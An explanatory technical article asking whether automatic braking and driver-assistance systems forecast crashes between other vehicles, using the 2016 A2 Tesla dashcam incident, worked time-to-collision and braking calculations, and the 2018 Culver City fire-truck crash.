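# Do automated driving systems predict collisions among several vehicles, or only react to the car ahead?

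## What would count as predicting a crash rather than reacting to one?

Many cars can now brake on their own. The simplest systems measure the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead and brake when a collision looks close, while the most elaborate do all of the driving. Engineers, regulators and journalists say these systems predict collisions, but they mean different things by it. A system may calculate that its own car is about to hit something. In principle, it may also calculate that two other cars are about to hit each other, and slow down in response. On 27 December 2016, a dashcam in the Netherlands recorded a Tesla sounding an alarm just before the two vehicles ahead of it crashed, and people who watched the clip disagreed about which calculation the car had made.

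### The crash on the A2

The car was a Tesla Model X, an electric SUV, on the A2 motorway near Eindhoven. AutoRAI's Dutch report, *Tesla remt vlak vóór heftig ongeluk op A2 (video!)*, put the crash at about four in the afternoon. It identified the car directly ahead of the Tesla as a red Opel Corsa, a small hatchback, and the one ahead of that as a black Hyundai Tucson, an SUV. ScienceAlert reported that the dashcam's readout showed 113 km/h. *Watch Tesla's Autopilot Appear to Avoid a Highway Collision* (Solomon, 2016) puts the start of a rapid beeping eight seconds into the 40-second clip. The Corsa then hits a rear corner of the Tucson, which rolls and ends up on its side. The Tesla stops short of the wreckage. Nobody was seriously injured.

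The *ego vehicle* is the one whose driving system is under discussion, here the Tesla. The *lead vehicle*, here the Corsa, is directly ahead of it in the same lane. The *second lead vehicle*, here the Tucson, is directly ahead of the lead vehicle, and the ego vehicle's driver often cannot see it. The *closing speed* of two vehicles is the rate at which the gap between them shrinks.

Reports disagree about how much of the Tucson was hidden. The first, Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot's new radar technology predicts an accident caught on dashcam*, described it as out of the Tesla driver's sight. ScienceAlert thought the Corsa hid only part of it. The motoring site autoevolution, in *Tesla Autopilot Detects an Accident Before It Happens*, reported seeing its brake lights through the Corsa's window.

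The timing is also uncertain. Electrek put the alert a fraction of a second before the impact, and ScienceAlert put it about a second before. The longest precise figure comes from *No, a Tesla didn't predict an accident and brake for it*, a January 2017 post on Brad Ideas, the blog of self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton. He has the Tesla braking around 1.4 seconds before the crash. At 113 km/h, a car travels 44 metres in that time and 16 metres in half a second, so the difference matters for judging how much warning the driver had. But Templeton's figure is for the braking, not the alert that Electrek timed. All these figures are estimates by people watching a video. If Templeton's and Electrek's were exact, the Tesla would have braked before it beeped, and neither account gives that order.

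Tesla confirmed that the beeping was the *forward collision warning* (FCW), which alerts the driver that a collision ahead is likely but does not itself brake. According to ABC Radio's *Tesla Autopilot Appears to Predict Accident in New Video* (2016), Tesla said the warning was "triggered by radar sensing the vehicle two cars ahead was slowing down." Three months earlier, Tesla had announced that its radar could detect such a vehicle by bouncing a signal under the one in between. HuffPost noted that a Tesla representative declined to comment on the authenticity of the footage.

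The clip doesn't show whether the car or its driver braked first, because the dashcam recorded the road and the beeping but not the driver's foot. The claim that the car braked first comes from Hans Noordsij, a Dutch Tesla owner who posted the clip on Twitter. Electrek and Gizmodo's *Watch Tesla's Autopilot Brake for a Crash Before It Even Happens* both relied on his word. Noordsij was not in the car and had received the footage in a WhatsApp message, according to Mic's *Tesla's Autopilot feature avoided a crash before it even happened*. In a comment under the blog post, Templeton suspected that the driver had braked as well.

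If the car did brake, more than one function could have caused it. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) applies the brakes when it detects a likely collision and the driver has not done enough to avoid it. *Adaptive cruise control* (ACC) holds a set speed, but slows the car when needed to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. Tesla's Autopilot combined ACC with automatic steering. Templeton believed that Autopilot was on and had done the braking, but autoevolution reported that it was off. The warning did not depend on Autopilot, and according to *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), neither did AEB. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was investigating Tesla's systems at the time of the crash and published that report three weeks later.

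The same findings give some reason for caution about Noordsij's account. NHTSA described a Tesla AEB system that would brake only if the radar and the camera agreed. By that description, an SUV that the camera could not see might have set off the alarm but not the emergency brakes. However, Tesla announced in *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) that the car would begin to brake mildly on radar alone once its data showed that false braking would be rare. It is unknown which of these applied to this Model X that afternoon. The warning is therefore firmer evidence than the braking, because Tesla acknowledged the warning and explained its cause.

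### Clairvoyance, or a car slowing down

Most of the press described the event as a prediction. Gizmodo called it "straight-up clairvoyance". Noordsij tweeted that nobody could have predicted the accident "but the radar did", and Quartz reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared the clip without comment. Engadget combined reaction and prediction, describing a car "reacting to a bad highway crash before it even starts", although it explained only that the system had detected the SUV stopping abruptly.

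According to Fox Sports' *Video appears to show Tesla predicting a crash before it happens*, the Tesla sensed a "significant closing rate between the two vehicles in front". That would be a forecast, or at least the data for one, because it concerns how fast the Corsa and the Tucson were approaching each other, not the Tesla. However, Fox Sports gave no source for the claim, and in its explanation to ABC, Tesla mentioned only one vehicle, which was slowing down.

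Templeton replied that radar measures the speed of each object it detects as well as the distance, so a car with a radar return from the Tucson would have detected something in its lane braking hard. He argued that it should then brake hard too, whatever the Corsa was about to do. He granted that the system could also have predicted that the Corsa would hit the Tucson if it kept going, but he thought the Corsa "plays little to no role" because the Tesla had to stop in either case.

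AnxietyRanger, a member of an online forum for Tesla owners, had already made this point the day after the clip appeared, writing that the car had no skill at predicting the paths of the cars in front and was "reacting to them." The writer at autoevolution estimated from the footage that the Tucson's brake lights came on about three seconds before the Tesla responded, long enough for a careful driver to have slowed down already. This is another estimate by eye, but if it is even roughly right, the system gave its warning only after the Tucson had been braking for some time.

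The same article also argued, less convincingly, that the Tesla could not have foreseen the crash because it could not have known that the Corsa's driver would fail to stop. That is true while the driver still has time to stop. Once the gap is too short for braking to prevent a crash, the driver's intentions no longer matter, and a computer with good measurements of both vehicles could calculate that they will collide. Templeton said that future systems could do this. The case against calling the warning a prediction is that nobody has produced evidence that the Tesla made such a calculation, and that the warning makes sense without one.

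### Whose future does the system compute?

The disagreement is partly about what "predict" means. By NHTSA's definition, a forward collision warning comes on when the system "predicts a crash with an object in the vehicle's forward path". Tesla's announcement described comparing successive radar snapshots with the car's speed and "expected path" to assess the probability of a collision. Both are forecasts, and even a very simple system has to project the ego vehicle's motion slightly ahead, because braking that began only at contact would be useless.

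The Tesla on the A2 probably predicted that it would hit the back of the Tucson, a crash that never happened. Templeton distinguished this from the crash in the headlines, which did happen but did not involve the Tesla. Both sides could agree that the car had made a prediction, but they disagreed about which vehicles the prediction included.

A hypothetical radar reading in Templeton's post shows that the possible answers differ only slightly. The radar detects one object in the lane 30 metres ahead, going 60 mph, and another 40 metres ahead, going 20 mph. Suppose the ego vehicle is also going 60 mph.

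A system with a *lead-only response* uses only the gap to the lead vehicle and that vehicle's motion. It detects no problem when the closing speed is zero and the gap stays at 30 metres. It brakes only when the lead vehicle slows down or hits something.

If the system also uses the second lead vehicle's motion, it can brake without predicting what the lead vehicle will do. The ego vehicle is closing on the second lead vehicle at 40 mph, about 18 metres a second, and would cover the 40 metres in a little over two seconds if neither changed speed, which is reason enough to brake. Such braking is a *several-vehicle response*, meaning that it depends on the measured motion of vehicles beyond or beside the lead vehicle but involves no forecast of a crash between them. A Tesla driver whose car had braked behind a later pile-up described this kind of response in Electrek (2018), saying the car had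 detected "the car in front of the car in front of me stopping". Electrek called this detecting "a potential accident 2 cars ahead", a stronger claim than the driver made.

*Prediction of others' collisions* also requires the system to compare the two other vehicles with each other. Their radar readings are 10 metres apart. If the lead vehicle is a small hatchback, it takes up about four of those metres, so its front bumper is about six metres from the vehicle ahead and closing at 18 metres a second. They will touch in about a third of a second, and no road car could lose that much speed in six metres. A system that worked this out, and braked because of it, would have done what the headlines claimed the Tesla did.

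With these numbers, the several-vehicle response and the forecast both make the car brake hard at the same moment, so an outside observer could not tell which calculation caused the braking. Someone watching the A2 clip could not tell either.

Electrek noticed that the alert sounds before the Corsa, the car directly ahead, brakes. (If autoevolution is right, the Corsa's brake lights never come on at all.) A system that tracked only the lead car would have had no obvious reason to give a warning at that point. Tesla's statement that the radar had sensed the vehicle two cars ahead removes the doubt that the Corsa might have been losing speed without braking, or that the Tesla, which Templeton put only just over a second behind, might have been gaining on it. Electrek concluded that the system was using the black SUV as well as the car in front, and on the evidence this is correct. The observation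 supports a response to several vehicles, but not the headline's claim that the system "predicts" a crash.

Templeton suggested a situation in which that response and a forecast would lead to different behaviour. The Tesla is in the lane to the right, with the same view of the two vehicles, but neither is in its path. Braking would still be wise, because vehicles that collide do not stay in their lanes, and Templeton noted that the red car moved into the right lane straight after the impact. He presumed that the Tesla would not have braked there, at least not before the crash. This was a guess, since Tesla had not commented, but he had a good reason for it. Emergency braking systems of the time largely responded only to objects in their own lane, because a car that braked for every slow or stopped vehicle alongside would be unusable in a traffic jam, next to a carpool lane moving at a different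 speed, or on any road with a broken-down car on the shoulder. To brake for a crash in the next lane but not for an ordinary queue there, a system would have to recognise that the two vehicles were about to hit each other.

### Driver assistance and self-driving

How much such a forecast is needed depends partly on who is responsible for the driving. Autopilot was *driver assistance*, in which the system controls speed, steering, or both while a person watches the road the whole time and steps in when necessary. NHTSA placed it at Level 1 on the car industry's scale of automation when only the cruise control was on, and at Level 2 when the automatic steering was on as well. A *self-driving* system does all the driving within the conditions set for it, and nobody in the car has to watch the road. Product names are a poor guide to which kind a system is. Tesla's FSD Supervised, which the Dutch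 authorities approved in April 2026, is a driver assistance system even though FSD stands for "Full Self-Driving". The Next Web describes it as such in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

NHTSA's investigators examined a number of Tesla crashes, most of which developed in less than three or four seconds. They judged that in most such events an attentive driver has a better grasp of the situation than the system, particularly an experienced driver who can "anticipate the actions of other drivers". The maker of a driver assistance system can leave that anticipation to the driver, but the maker of a self-driving system has to build it into the car.

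Templeton expected self-driving cars to eventually predict other vehicles' accidents. He wrote on Brad Ideas that the cars were already tracking everything ahead of them and extrapolating where each object would go, which should show when two vehicles were on course to collide and when the collision had become unavoidable. In January 2017, he knew of no team that had announced a system that did this.

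## How does automatic braking decide that a collision is coming?

Automatic braking in ordinary cars compares the ego vehicle with each object in front of it, whereas the forecast Templeton had in mind compares two other vehicles with each other. The comparison with the ego vehicle takes only a little arithmetic. Carmakers seldom publish their algorithms, but *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025), a study of unnecessary braking, describes one in full. That algorithm is deliberately simple and takes its braking thresholds from PreSafe, a commercial system introduced in 2009.

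### From a sensor reading to the brakes

The system first has to detect what is ahead, usually with a camera, a radar or both. According to Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, the camera usually helps to identify the object as a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the radar measures its distance and closing speed. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a design in which the radar first finds an object and the software then checks only the patch of the camera image where that object should be. This check takes about 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 for the whole image.

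One reading is not enough to act on, because radar also picks up stray echoes. The system therefore tracks each object by matching readings from successive frames, which gives a steadier estimate of its position and speed.

The system must also work out which objects are in the way. A car parked on the outside of a bend is briefly straight ahead of an approaching vehicle, and the system can rule it out only by projecting the ego vehicle's path around the curve. Betschinske and Peters's algorithm predicts where every road user in view will be over the next five seconds, using its position, heading, turning rate, speed and acceleration. The algorithm discards oncoming vehicles, then calculates the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and each of the others, and predicts a collision if that distance reaches zero.

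The algorithm acts on the prediction only if it persists for more than 0.3 seconds, about eight frames. It then brakes moderately once contact is less than 1.6 seconds away, and as hard as it can below 0.6 seconds. Production systems usually warn the driver first. Cellina, Donà and colleagues (*Will it stop?*, 2026) tested two recent cars on a Dutch track for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the warning typically sounded about a second before emergency braking began.

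According to *Benefit Estimation Model for Pedestrian Auto Brake Functionality*, Volvo's first two generations of AEB braked at up to 5 m/s². The third, launched in the 2011 S60, could reach 10 m/s², about as much as tyres can manage on a dry road.

Betschinske and Peters' algorithm predicts a path for every vehicle in view, but it checks each path only against the ego vehicle's. It would not respond if the predicted paths of two other vehicles led to a collision, even though it already has much of the data needed for the forecast that the headlines credited to the Tesla.

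### Time to collision and required deceleration

The thresholds of 1.6 and 0.6 seconds refer to *time to collision* (TTC), the time until contact. In its simplest form, it assumes that neither vehicle changes speed:

TTC = gap / closing speed

A second measure, *required deceleration*, is the constant braking that would just avoid contact. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, it is:

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

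Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a car holding a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h). The closing speed is 10 m/s. When the gap is 50 metres, TTC is 5 seconds, and braking at a gentle 1 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. If nobody brakes, the gap shrinks to 15 metres after 3.5 seconds, TTC falls to 1.5 seconds, and the required deceleration rises to 3.3 m/s².

Betschinske and Peters' algorithm would have stepped in just before that point, at 16 metres. If it braked at 5 m/s², the limit of Volvo's early systems, the ego vehicle would lose the excess 10 m/s in two seconds and end up 6 metres behind the other car. (This ignores the short delay while the brakes build up pressure.)

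This example shows that AEB can brake even when the lead vehicle's speed stays constant. The lead-only system in Templeton's radar example had to wait for the lead car to change speed only because the closing speed was zero.

That case exposes a weakness in both formulas. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the one in front starts to brake at 6 m/s². At that instant the closing speed is still zero, so the simple TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is nil. A better version of TTC includes acceleration, and finds the time *t* at which:

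gap = closing speed × *t* + ½ × relative acceleration × *t*²

The relative acceleration is the rate at which the closing speed grows, here 6 m/s². The equation gives contact in 3.2 seconds if the ego vehicle does not brake. Required deceleration needs a similar correction. The lead vehicle will cover 75 metres before it stops, so the ego vehicle has 105 metres to stop and must brake at 4.3 m/s².

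These figures hold only if the driver in front keeps braking. If that driver brakes only briefly, the predicted collision never happens. Acceleration is also harder to measure than speed, because the system has to estimate it from changes in speed over several frames, and small errors in each reading add up. The equation also stops working once the lead vehicle has stopped, because it would then have the vehicle reversing. Betschinske and Peters' model avoids this by keeping a braking vehicle stationary once it has stopped.

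Another weakness of TTC, which matters more at high speed, is that cars with the same TTC can need very different amounts of braking. Combining the two simple formulas gives a required deceleration equal to the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at a given TTC, a car closing three times as fast must brake three times as hard.

| TTC | Gap when closing at 10 m/s | Required deceleration | Gap when closing at 30 m/s | Required deceleration |
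|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 50 m | 1.0 m/s² | 150 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 25 m | 2.0 m/s² | 75 m | 6.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² | 45 m | 10.0 m/s² |
| 0.6 s | 6 m | 8.3 m/s² | 18 m | 25.0 m/s² |

A car closing at 30 m/s on a stationary queue needs full braking 1.5 seconds before impact to stop in time. If it waits until 0.6 seconds before impact, it will crash even with full braking. A system that brakes only when the time to collision (TTC) falls below a threshold can therefore act too late to prevent the crash. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) lists this among the reasons why cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) still crash.

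*Optimizing Collision Warnings* (2026) proposes using *time to brake* instead, which is the time left before the car must start braking. It accounts for how hard the car can brake and how long its brakes take to respond. If a car's brakes reach a deceleration of 10 m/s² instantly, and it is 50 metres behind another car and closing at 10 m/s, it has 4.5 seconds left to start braking. If the same car is closing at 30 m/s from 150 metres, its TTC is still 5 seconds, but it must start braking within 3.5 seconds.

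Another measure, the *brake threat number*, is the required deceleration divided by the car's maximum. If it is above one, the brakes alone can no longer prevent the crash. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) uses all three measures in its safety monitor because a simple rule on the car's own computer can evaluate them and always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

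Time to brake and the brake threat number both depend on road grip, which may be unknown. On snow the achievable deceleration may be a fraction of 10 m/s², and a system set up for a dry road will brake too late. Petin (2025), in *Development of an Adaptive Algorithm for the Automatic Emergency Braking System*, tested a prototype that adjusted to the grip on dry, wet and snowy surfaces. It avoided collisions better than a system with fixed assumptions, particularly on slippery roads, with few extra false interventions.

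### How adaptive cruise control differs

Adaptive cruise control can slow the car in the same situations without calculating that a collision is coming. It adjusts the car's speed continuously, and a textbook control law for following one vehicle is:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − desired gap) − *k*₂ × closing speed

The desired gap is usually the ego vehicle's speed multiplied by a time that the driver selects. Engineers choose the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, which set how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. When the road ahead is clear, or when following the formula would take the car above the driver's set speed, the system holds the set speed.

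For the same two cars, at 30 and 20 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives a desired gap of 45 metres. With illustrative values of *k*₁ = 0.05 and *k*₂ = 0.3, the two terms cancel out at 105 metres, and the car brakes from there on. At 80 metres it is slowing at 1.25 m/s², although TTC is still 8 seconds. As the car slows, the closing speed and the desired gap both fall, and it eventually settles 30 metres behind the lead vehicle at 20 m/s. By contrast, Betschinske and Peters' emergency system would have done nothing until the gap was 16 metres.

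If cruise control did the braking on the A2, the Tesla could have slowed down before the crash without predicting any collision, even one involving itself.

Cruise control also can't brake as hard as AEB. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined a 2014 Tesla Model S after the crash described below. According to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019), the car's cruise control could brake at no more than 0.5 g, or about 4.9 m/s². If harder braking was needed, the car sounded an alert, and only AEB could apply the brakes fully.

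Cellina and colleagues compared cruise control and AEB by driving their test cars at a stationary dummy vehicle. Under cruise control, mild braking of about 2 m/s² began at widely varying times, in a few runs more than 3.6 seconds before contact, and braking above 5 m/s² began about one second before contact. AEB braked late and went from mild to hard braking almost at once. The paper calls the AEB response "predominantly reactive", meaning that the braking is late and abrupt, not that it happens without a forecast.

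### Why emergency braking waits

Most situations with a TTC of 5 seconds, and many with a much shorter one, end without a crash because the driver ahead speeds up or turns off, or the ego vehicle's own driver brakes or changes lane. A car with good measurements could brake at a TTC of 5 seconds, but braking in these situations would be a *false activation*. Betschinske and Peters point out that false activations can cause the vehicle behind to crash into the car and can make drivers distrust the system.

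In their own tests, they ran the algorithm on drone recordings of real traffic and calculated when each car would have braked if it had carried the system. It would never have braked in nearly 36,000 km of driving on open motorway, but at intersections it would have braked at least 169 times in 602 km, or about once every 3.6 km. Drivers do not crash that often, so in almost all of these cases people avoided a collision without the system. A carmaker could not sell a system that braked so often, even though this one already waited until 1.6 seconds before the predicted impact.

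The possibility that the driver will steer makes the decision even harder. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² needs about 0.9 seconds to move two metres across, however fast it is approaching the obstacle, but the time needed for braking grows with speed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, full braking can prevent a collision if it starts half a second before contact. By then it is too late for a swerve, so automatic braking is unlikely to interrupt one. At 30 m/s, full braking has to start 1.5 seconds before contact, when the driver still has more than half a second to decide to steer around the obstacle. The system must then either brake when the driver may have been about to swerve, or wait until braking can only reduce the force of the crash.

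The most cautious rule is to brake only once no physically possible path avoids the collision, according to the review of earlier work in *Corridor-Based Monitoring*. This almost eliminates unnecessary braking if the measurements are right, but at high speed the car brakes too late to prevent a crash.

In *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection*, Coelingh reported that Volvo's third-generation system, an early production system, could avoid collisions at up to 35 km/h and, at higher speeds, could reduce the impact speed by 35 km/h.

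Designers also let the driver overrule the system. In the 2014 Model S, steering or pressing the accelerator ended the emergency braking. Transport Canada's *How this technology works* also gives turning the steering wheel as an example of an override. This protects a driver who is swerving on purpose, but software cannot always tell a deliberate swerve from a clumsy movement. Cellina and colleagues told their test drivers to steer as little as possible, in case steering registered as a sign of driver control and suppressed the braking. They also found that the approach speed had varied about six times as much in runs where AEB failed as in runs where it worked. They suspected that the systems had registered the uneven speed as driver intervention, but the comparison covered only five failures and seven successes, too few to confirm this.

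Carmakers and the US regulator have argued over how early the brakes should come on. In 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that requires AEB to avoid contact in track tests at up to 100 km/h. According to Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*, the carmakers' trade group replied that cars would brake "far in advance of what a typical driver" would expect, and that other drivers would rear-end them. A car closing at 100 km/h must begin full braking about 1.4 seconds before contact, roughly half a second before it becomes too late to swerve, which partly supports the objection. NHTSA kept the requirement in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), answering that the rule requires a car not to hit the target but does not dictate when it should brake.

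False activations have also led to investigations of carmakers. In 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 695,000 Teslas after drivers complained of unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had issued a software update in early 2022. The Chinese news site TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026) lists 300 reports when the inquiry began, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026.

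### Stationary objects and the Culver City crash

The need to avoid false activations also explains the best-known failing of these systems, that they can drive into parked vehicles. Radar measures closing speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency. In a car travelling at 30 m/s, it measures a closing speed of 30 m/s for every stationary object straight ahead, whether that is a broken-down lorry, a drain cover or a sign above the road. Conventional automotive radar measured distance, horizontal direction and speed, but *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes that only recent designs have added height. Older radar therefore could not reliably tell a sign above the road from a lorry on it.

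In a 2016 statement reproduced in Just Auto's *Tesla to make more use of radar for autopilot*, Tesla said that radar readings often look like a collision course when a car approaches a sign at the top of a rise or a bridge where the road dips underneath. The car can't wait for the slope to change, because by then it would be too late to brake. Tesla's answer was to have its cars record where such objects were and compare when the software would have braked with what the drivers did.

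A simpler solution was to ignore anything that had never moved. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, an owner's manual page from the parts and service brand for Ram and Jeep, says that if the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and the next one is stopped, cruise control will not react to the stopped vehicle. The system treats it as a stationary object because it "did not previously detect movement from it". A vehicle that the radar has already tracked in motion is easier to handle because its movement rules out a bridge. The Tucson on the A2 was moving when it began to brake, so such a filter would not have made the Tesla ignore it.

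The filter can also remove moving vehicles. A stationary object's closing speed is lower the further it is to one side. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, a lamp post 48 degrees to the side has a closing speed of 20 m/s, the same as a vehicle directly ahead travelling at 10 m/s. Radar can separate the two by direction, but strong echoes from stationary objects spill over into neighbouring directions. The experimental system in *RaMOD* (2026) therefore discards the whole range of closing speeds that stationary objects could produce, so it loses some moving road users, mainly those ahead that are going the same way much more slowly.

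On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S hit a fire truck parked diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The truck's emergency lights were on, and its crew was attending to an earlier crash. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data. Autopilot was on, and the Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph (34 km/h). Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle moved into the next lane to go around the fire truck. Engineers call it a *cut-out* when the lead vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a slow or stationary vehicle beyond it.

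With no lead vehicle to follow, the cruise control accelerated as designed towards its set speed of 80 mph. The system detected a stationary object only 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded the collision warning, but AEB did not activate. The Tesla hit the truck at about 31 mph (50 km/h), and nobody was hurt. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and reliance on the system, along with an Autopilot design that allowed him to stop paying attention.

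The threat measures could no longer help by the time the warning came. The Tesla was travelling at 31 mph and was 0.49 seconds from contact, so stopping in time would have required a deceleration of about 14 m/s², more than any ordinary car's brakes can deliver. Three seconds before impact, it was still travelling at about 21 mph and was roughly 35 metres from the truck, judging by its speed over the remaining distance. Braking at 1.3 m/s² would have been enough then, and the cruise control could brake almost four times as hard. The failure came earlier in the process, in detecting the truck and accepting it as an obstacle.

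The exact cause is harder to determine. Tesla's AEB required the radar and camera to agree, and Tesla told the investigators that an unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent that agreement. The investigators did not have the camera's data. The NTSB added that after a cut-out, a system has the stationary vehicle in view for very little time.

Newer sensors reduce the need to ignore stationary objects. *4D radar* measures height as well as distance, horizontal direction and speed. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that this lets software place each echo in three dimensions, which it must do to tell a bridge from a lorry. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* notes that the echoes still include clutter from road surfaces and guardrails, and ghost objects that appear when a signal bounces off more than one surface.

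Production cars have improved too. NHTSA reported that in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. In Cellina and colleagues' tests in March 2026, cruise control stopped for the stationary dummy in nearly every standard run, with some failures at 80 km/h and above. The cars in these runs had a clear view of the target from a distance, whereas the Tesla in Culver City did not have a clear view until the vehicle in front moved aside.

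## What must a system know to foresee a crash between two other vehicles?

To foresee a crash between two other vehicles, a system has to measure both at once and make assumptions about their drivers. The Tesla in Culver City had to stop for only one obstacle, and the calculation was simple once the vehicle hiding that obstacle had moved aside.

### Measurements and guesses

In the simplest case, the lead vehicle runs into the back of the second lead vehicle. The table lists what a system needs to forecast that crash, assuming the ego vehicle's radar can detect the second lead vehicle.

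| Quantity | How the ego vehicle could get it |
|---|---|
| Gap to the lead vehicle | Measures it |
| Gap between the lead vehicle and the second lead vehicle | Measures most of it, but has to guess the lead vehicle's length |
| Speeds of all three vehicles | Measures them |
| Second lead vehicle's deceleration | Estimates the present value, guesses how long it will last |
| Lead driver's reaction time | Guesses |
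| Lead driver's room to swerve | Sees part of the next lane, guesses whether the driver will use it |
| Braking limits | Guesses, to some extent even for its own brakes |
| Motion after the impact | Guesses |

The gap between the two vehicles ahead depends on the length of the nearer one, which a camera directly behind it cannot see. If their rear ends are 34.5 metres apart, the gap is 30 metres when the nearer vehicle is a 4.5-metre hatchback, but only 18 metres when it is a 16.5-metre articulated lorry.

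The lead driver's reaction time is harder to know. In *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025) simulated emergency braking on a motorway, assuming that drivers react in 2.5 seconds without a warning system and 0.75 seconds with one. A system in a vehicle behind cannot tell which figure applies until the brake lights come on.

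The driver may also steer. According to earlier research reviewed in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, drivers often brake even where steering might work better, and they are more likely to swerve when the time to collision is below 1.8 seconds or above 2.2. A computer model of human drivers in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) also varied its response when following another car, and it braked, braked and swerved, or occasionally only swerved, depending on the speed and the gap.

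Braking limits vary with the car and the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists replacement brakes and tyres, low tyre pressure and the strength of the driver's leg among the things that can make a car ahead stop sooner than expected. The ego vehicle's brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. Two cars on the same stretch of road can also have different grip, for example if one car's tyres are in a cleared track through snow and the other's are slightly to the side, on ice.

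What happens after the impact depends on the masses of the two vehicles, which radar doesn't measure. If the vehicles stick together, they move on at a common speed, as *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) explains:

common speed = (mass₁ × speed₁ + mass₂ × speed₂) / (mass₁ + mass₂)

If the two vehicles bounce apart, the calculation also needs the *restitution coefficient*, the speed at which they separate divided by the speed at which they met. *On the Mutual Coefficient of Restitution in Two Car Collinear Collisions* gives the formulas for cars that collide in a straight line. Real collisions are often off-centre, and Ghosh, Orlando and Chakrabarty (2026) note that the resulting sideways motion and spin can rapidly push a vehicle off its path.

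### Three cars at 30 m/s

An example shows how much these guesses matter. Three cars are travelling in one lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The second lead vehicle is 30 metres ahead of the lead vehicle, which is 4.5 metres long. The ego vehicle is 33 metres behind the lead vehicle, a gap of 1.1 seconds, which is close to Templeton's estimate for the Tesla on the A2. At time zero the second lead vehicle starts to brake at 8 m/s², and the lead driver does nothing. The ego vehicle can also brake at 8 m/s², but it starts braking 0.5 seconds after its system decides to.

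The lead vehicle closes the 30 metres in a time *t* given by:

½ × 8 × *t*² = 30, so *t* = 2.74 seconds

By then the lead vehicle has travelled 82 metres, and the second lead vehicle has slowed to 8.1 m/s. If the cars have equal masses and lock together, they continue at the average of their speeds, 19 m/s. If the wreck then slides to a halt at 7 m/s², it covers another 26 metres. Measured from where the front of the ego vehicle was at time zero, the rear of the wreck comes to rest at:

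33 + 82 + 26 = 141 metres

The ego vehicle needs 56 metres to stop from 30 m/s once its brakes are on. Its total distance is therefore:

30 × (time of decision + 0.5) + 56

A system that responds only to the lead vehicle has nothing to react to until the impact, because the lead vehicle holds its speed until then. The system decides to brake at 2.74 seconds, needs 153 metres to stop, and hits the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

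Suppose instead that the system also tracks the second lead vehicle and brakes when the simple time to collision (TTC) with it falls to 3 seconds. That vehicle starts 67.5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, including the length of the car in between. After 2.1 seconds, the TTC reaches 3 seconds because the gap has shrunk to 50 metres and the closing speed has risen to 16.7 m/s. The ego vehicle stops after 134 metres, 7 metres short of the wreck.

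A system that predicted the collision between the other two vehicles could act earlier. If the second lead vehicle keeps braking, it will stop after 56 metres, which leaves the lead vehicle 86 metres in which to stop. The lead vehicle needs 56 metres for braking, so it can travel the other 30 at full speed, which takes one second. After that, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. When two cars have the same speed and the same brakes, the follower must always start braking within the time gap between them. If the ego vehicle's system decides to brake at the 1.0-second mark, the ego vehicle needs 101 metres and stops 40 metres short of the wreck.

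This deadline depends on guesses about how hard the lead vehicle can brake and whether the second driver will keep braking. The deadline is 1.4 seconds if the lead vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², but 0.4 seconds if it can manage only 6 m/s². If the second driver releases the pedal after 1.5 seconds, at 18 m/s, the lead vehicle is still 21 metres behind and needs only 9 metres of that gap to slow to the same speed, so a system that had classified the crash as unavoidable at 1.0 second would have been wrong.

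Steering also changes the deadline. A two-metre swerve takes about 0.9 seconds, so the lead driver could start one as late as about 1.8 seconds and still get clear, if the next lane was free. A more cautious system would wait until neither braking nor steering could prevent the crash. It would need 127 metres and still stop 14 metres short.

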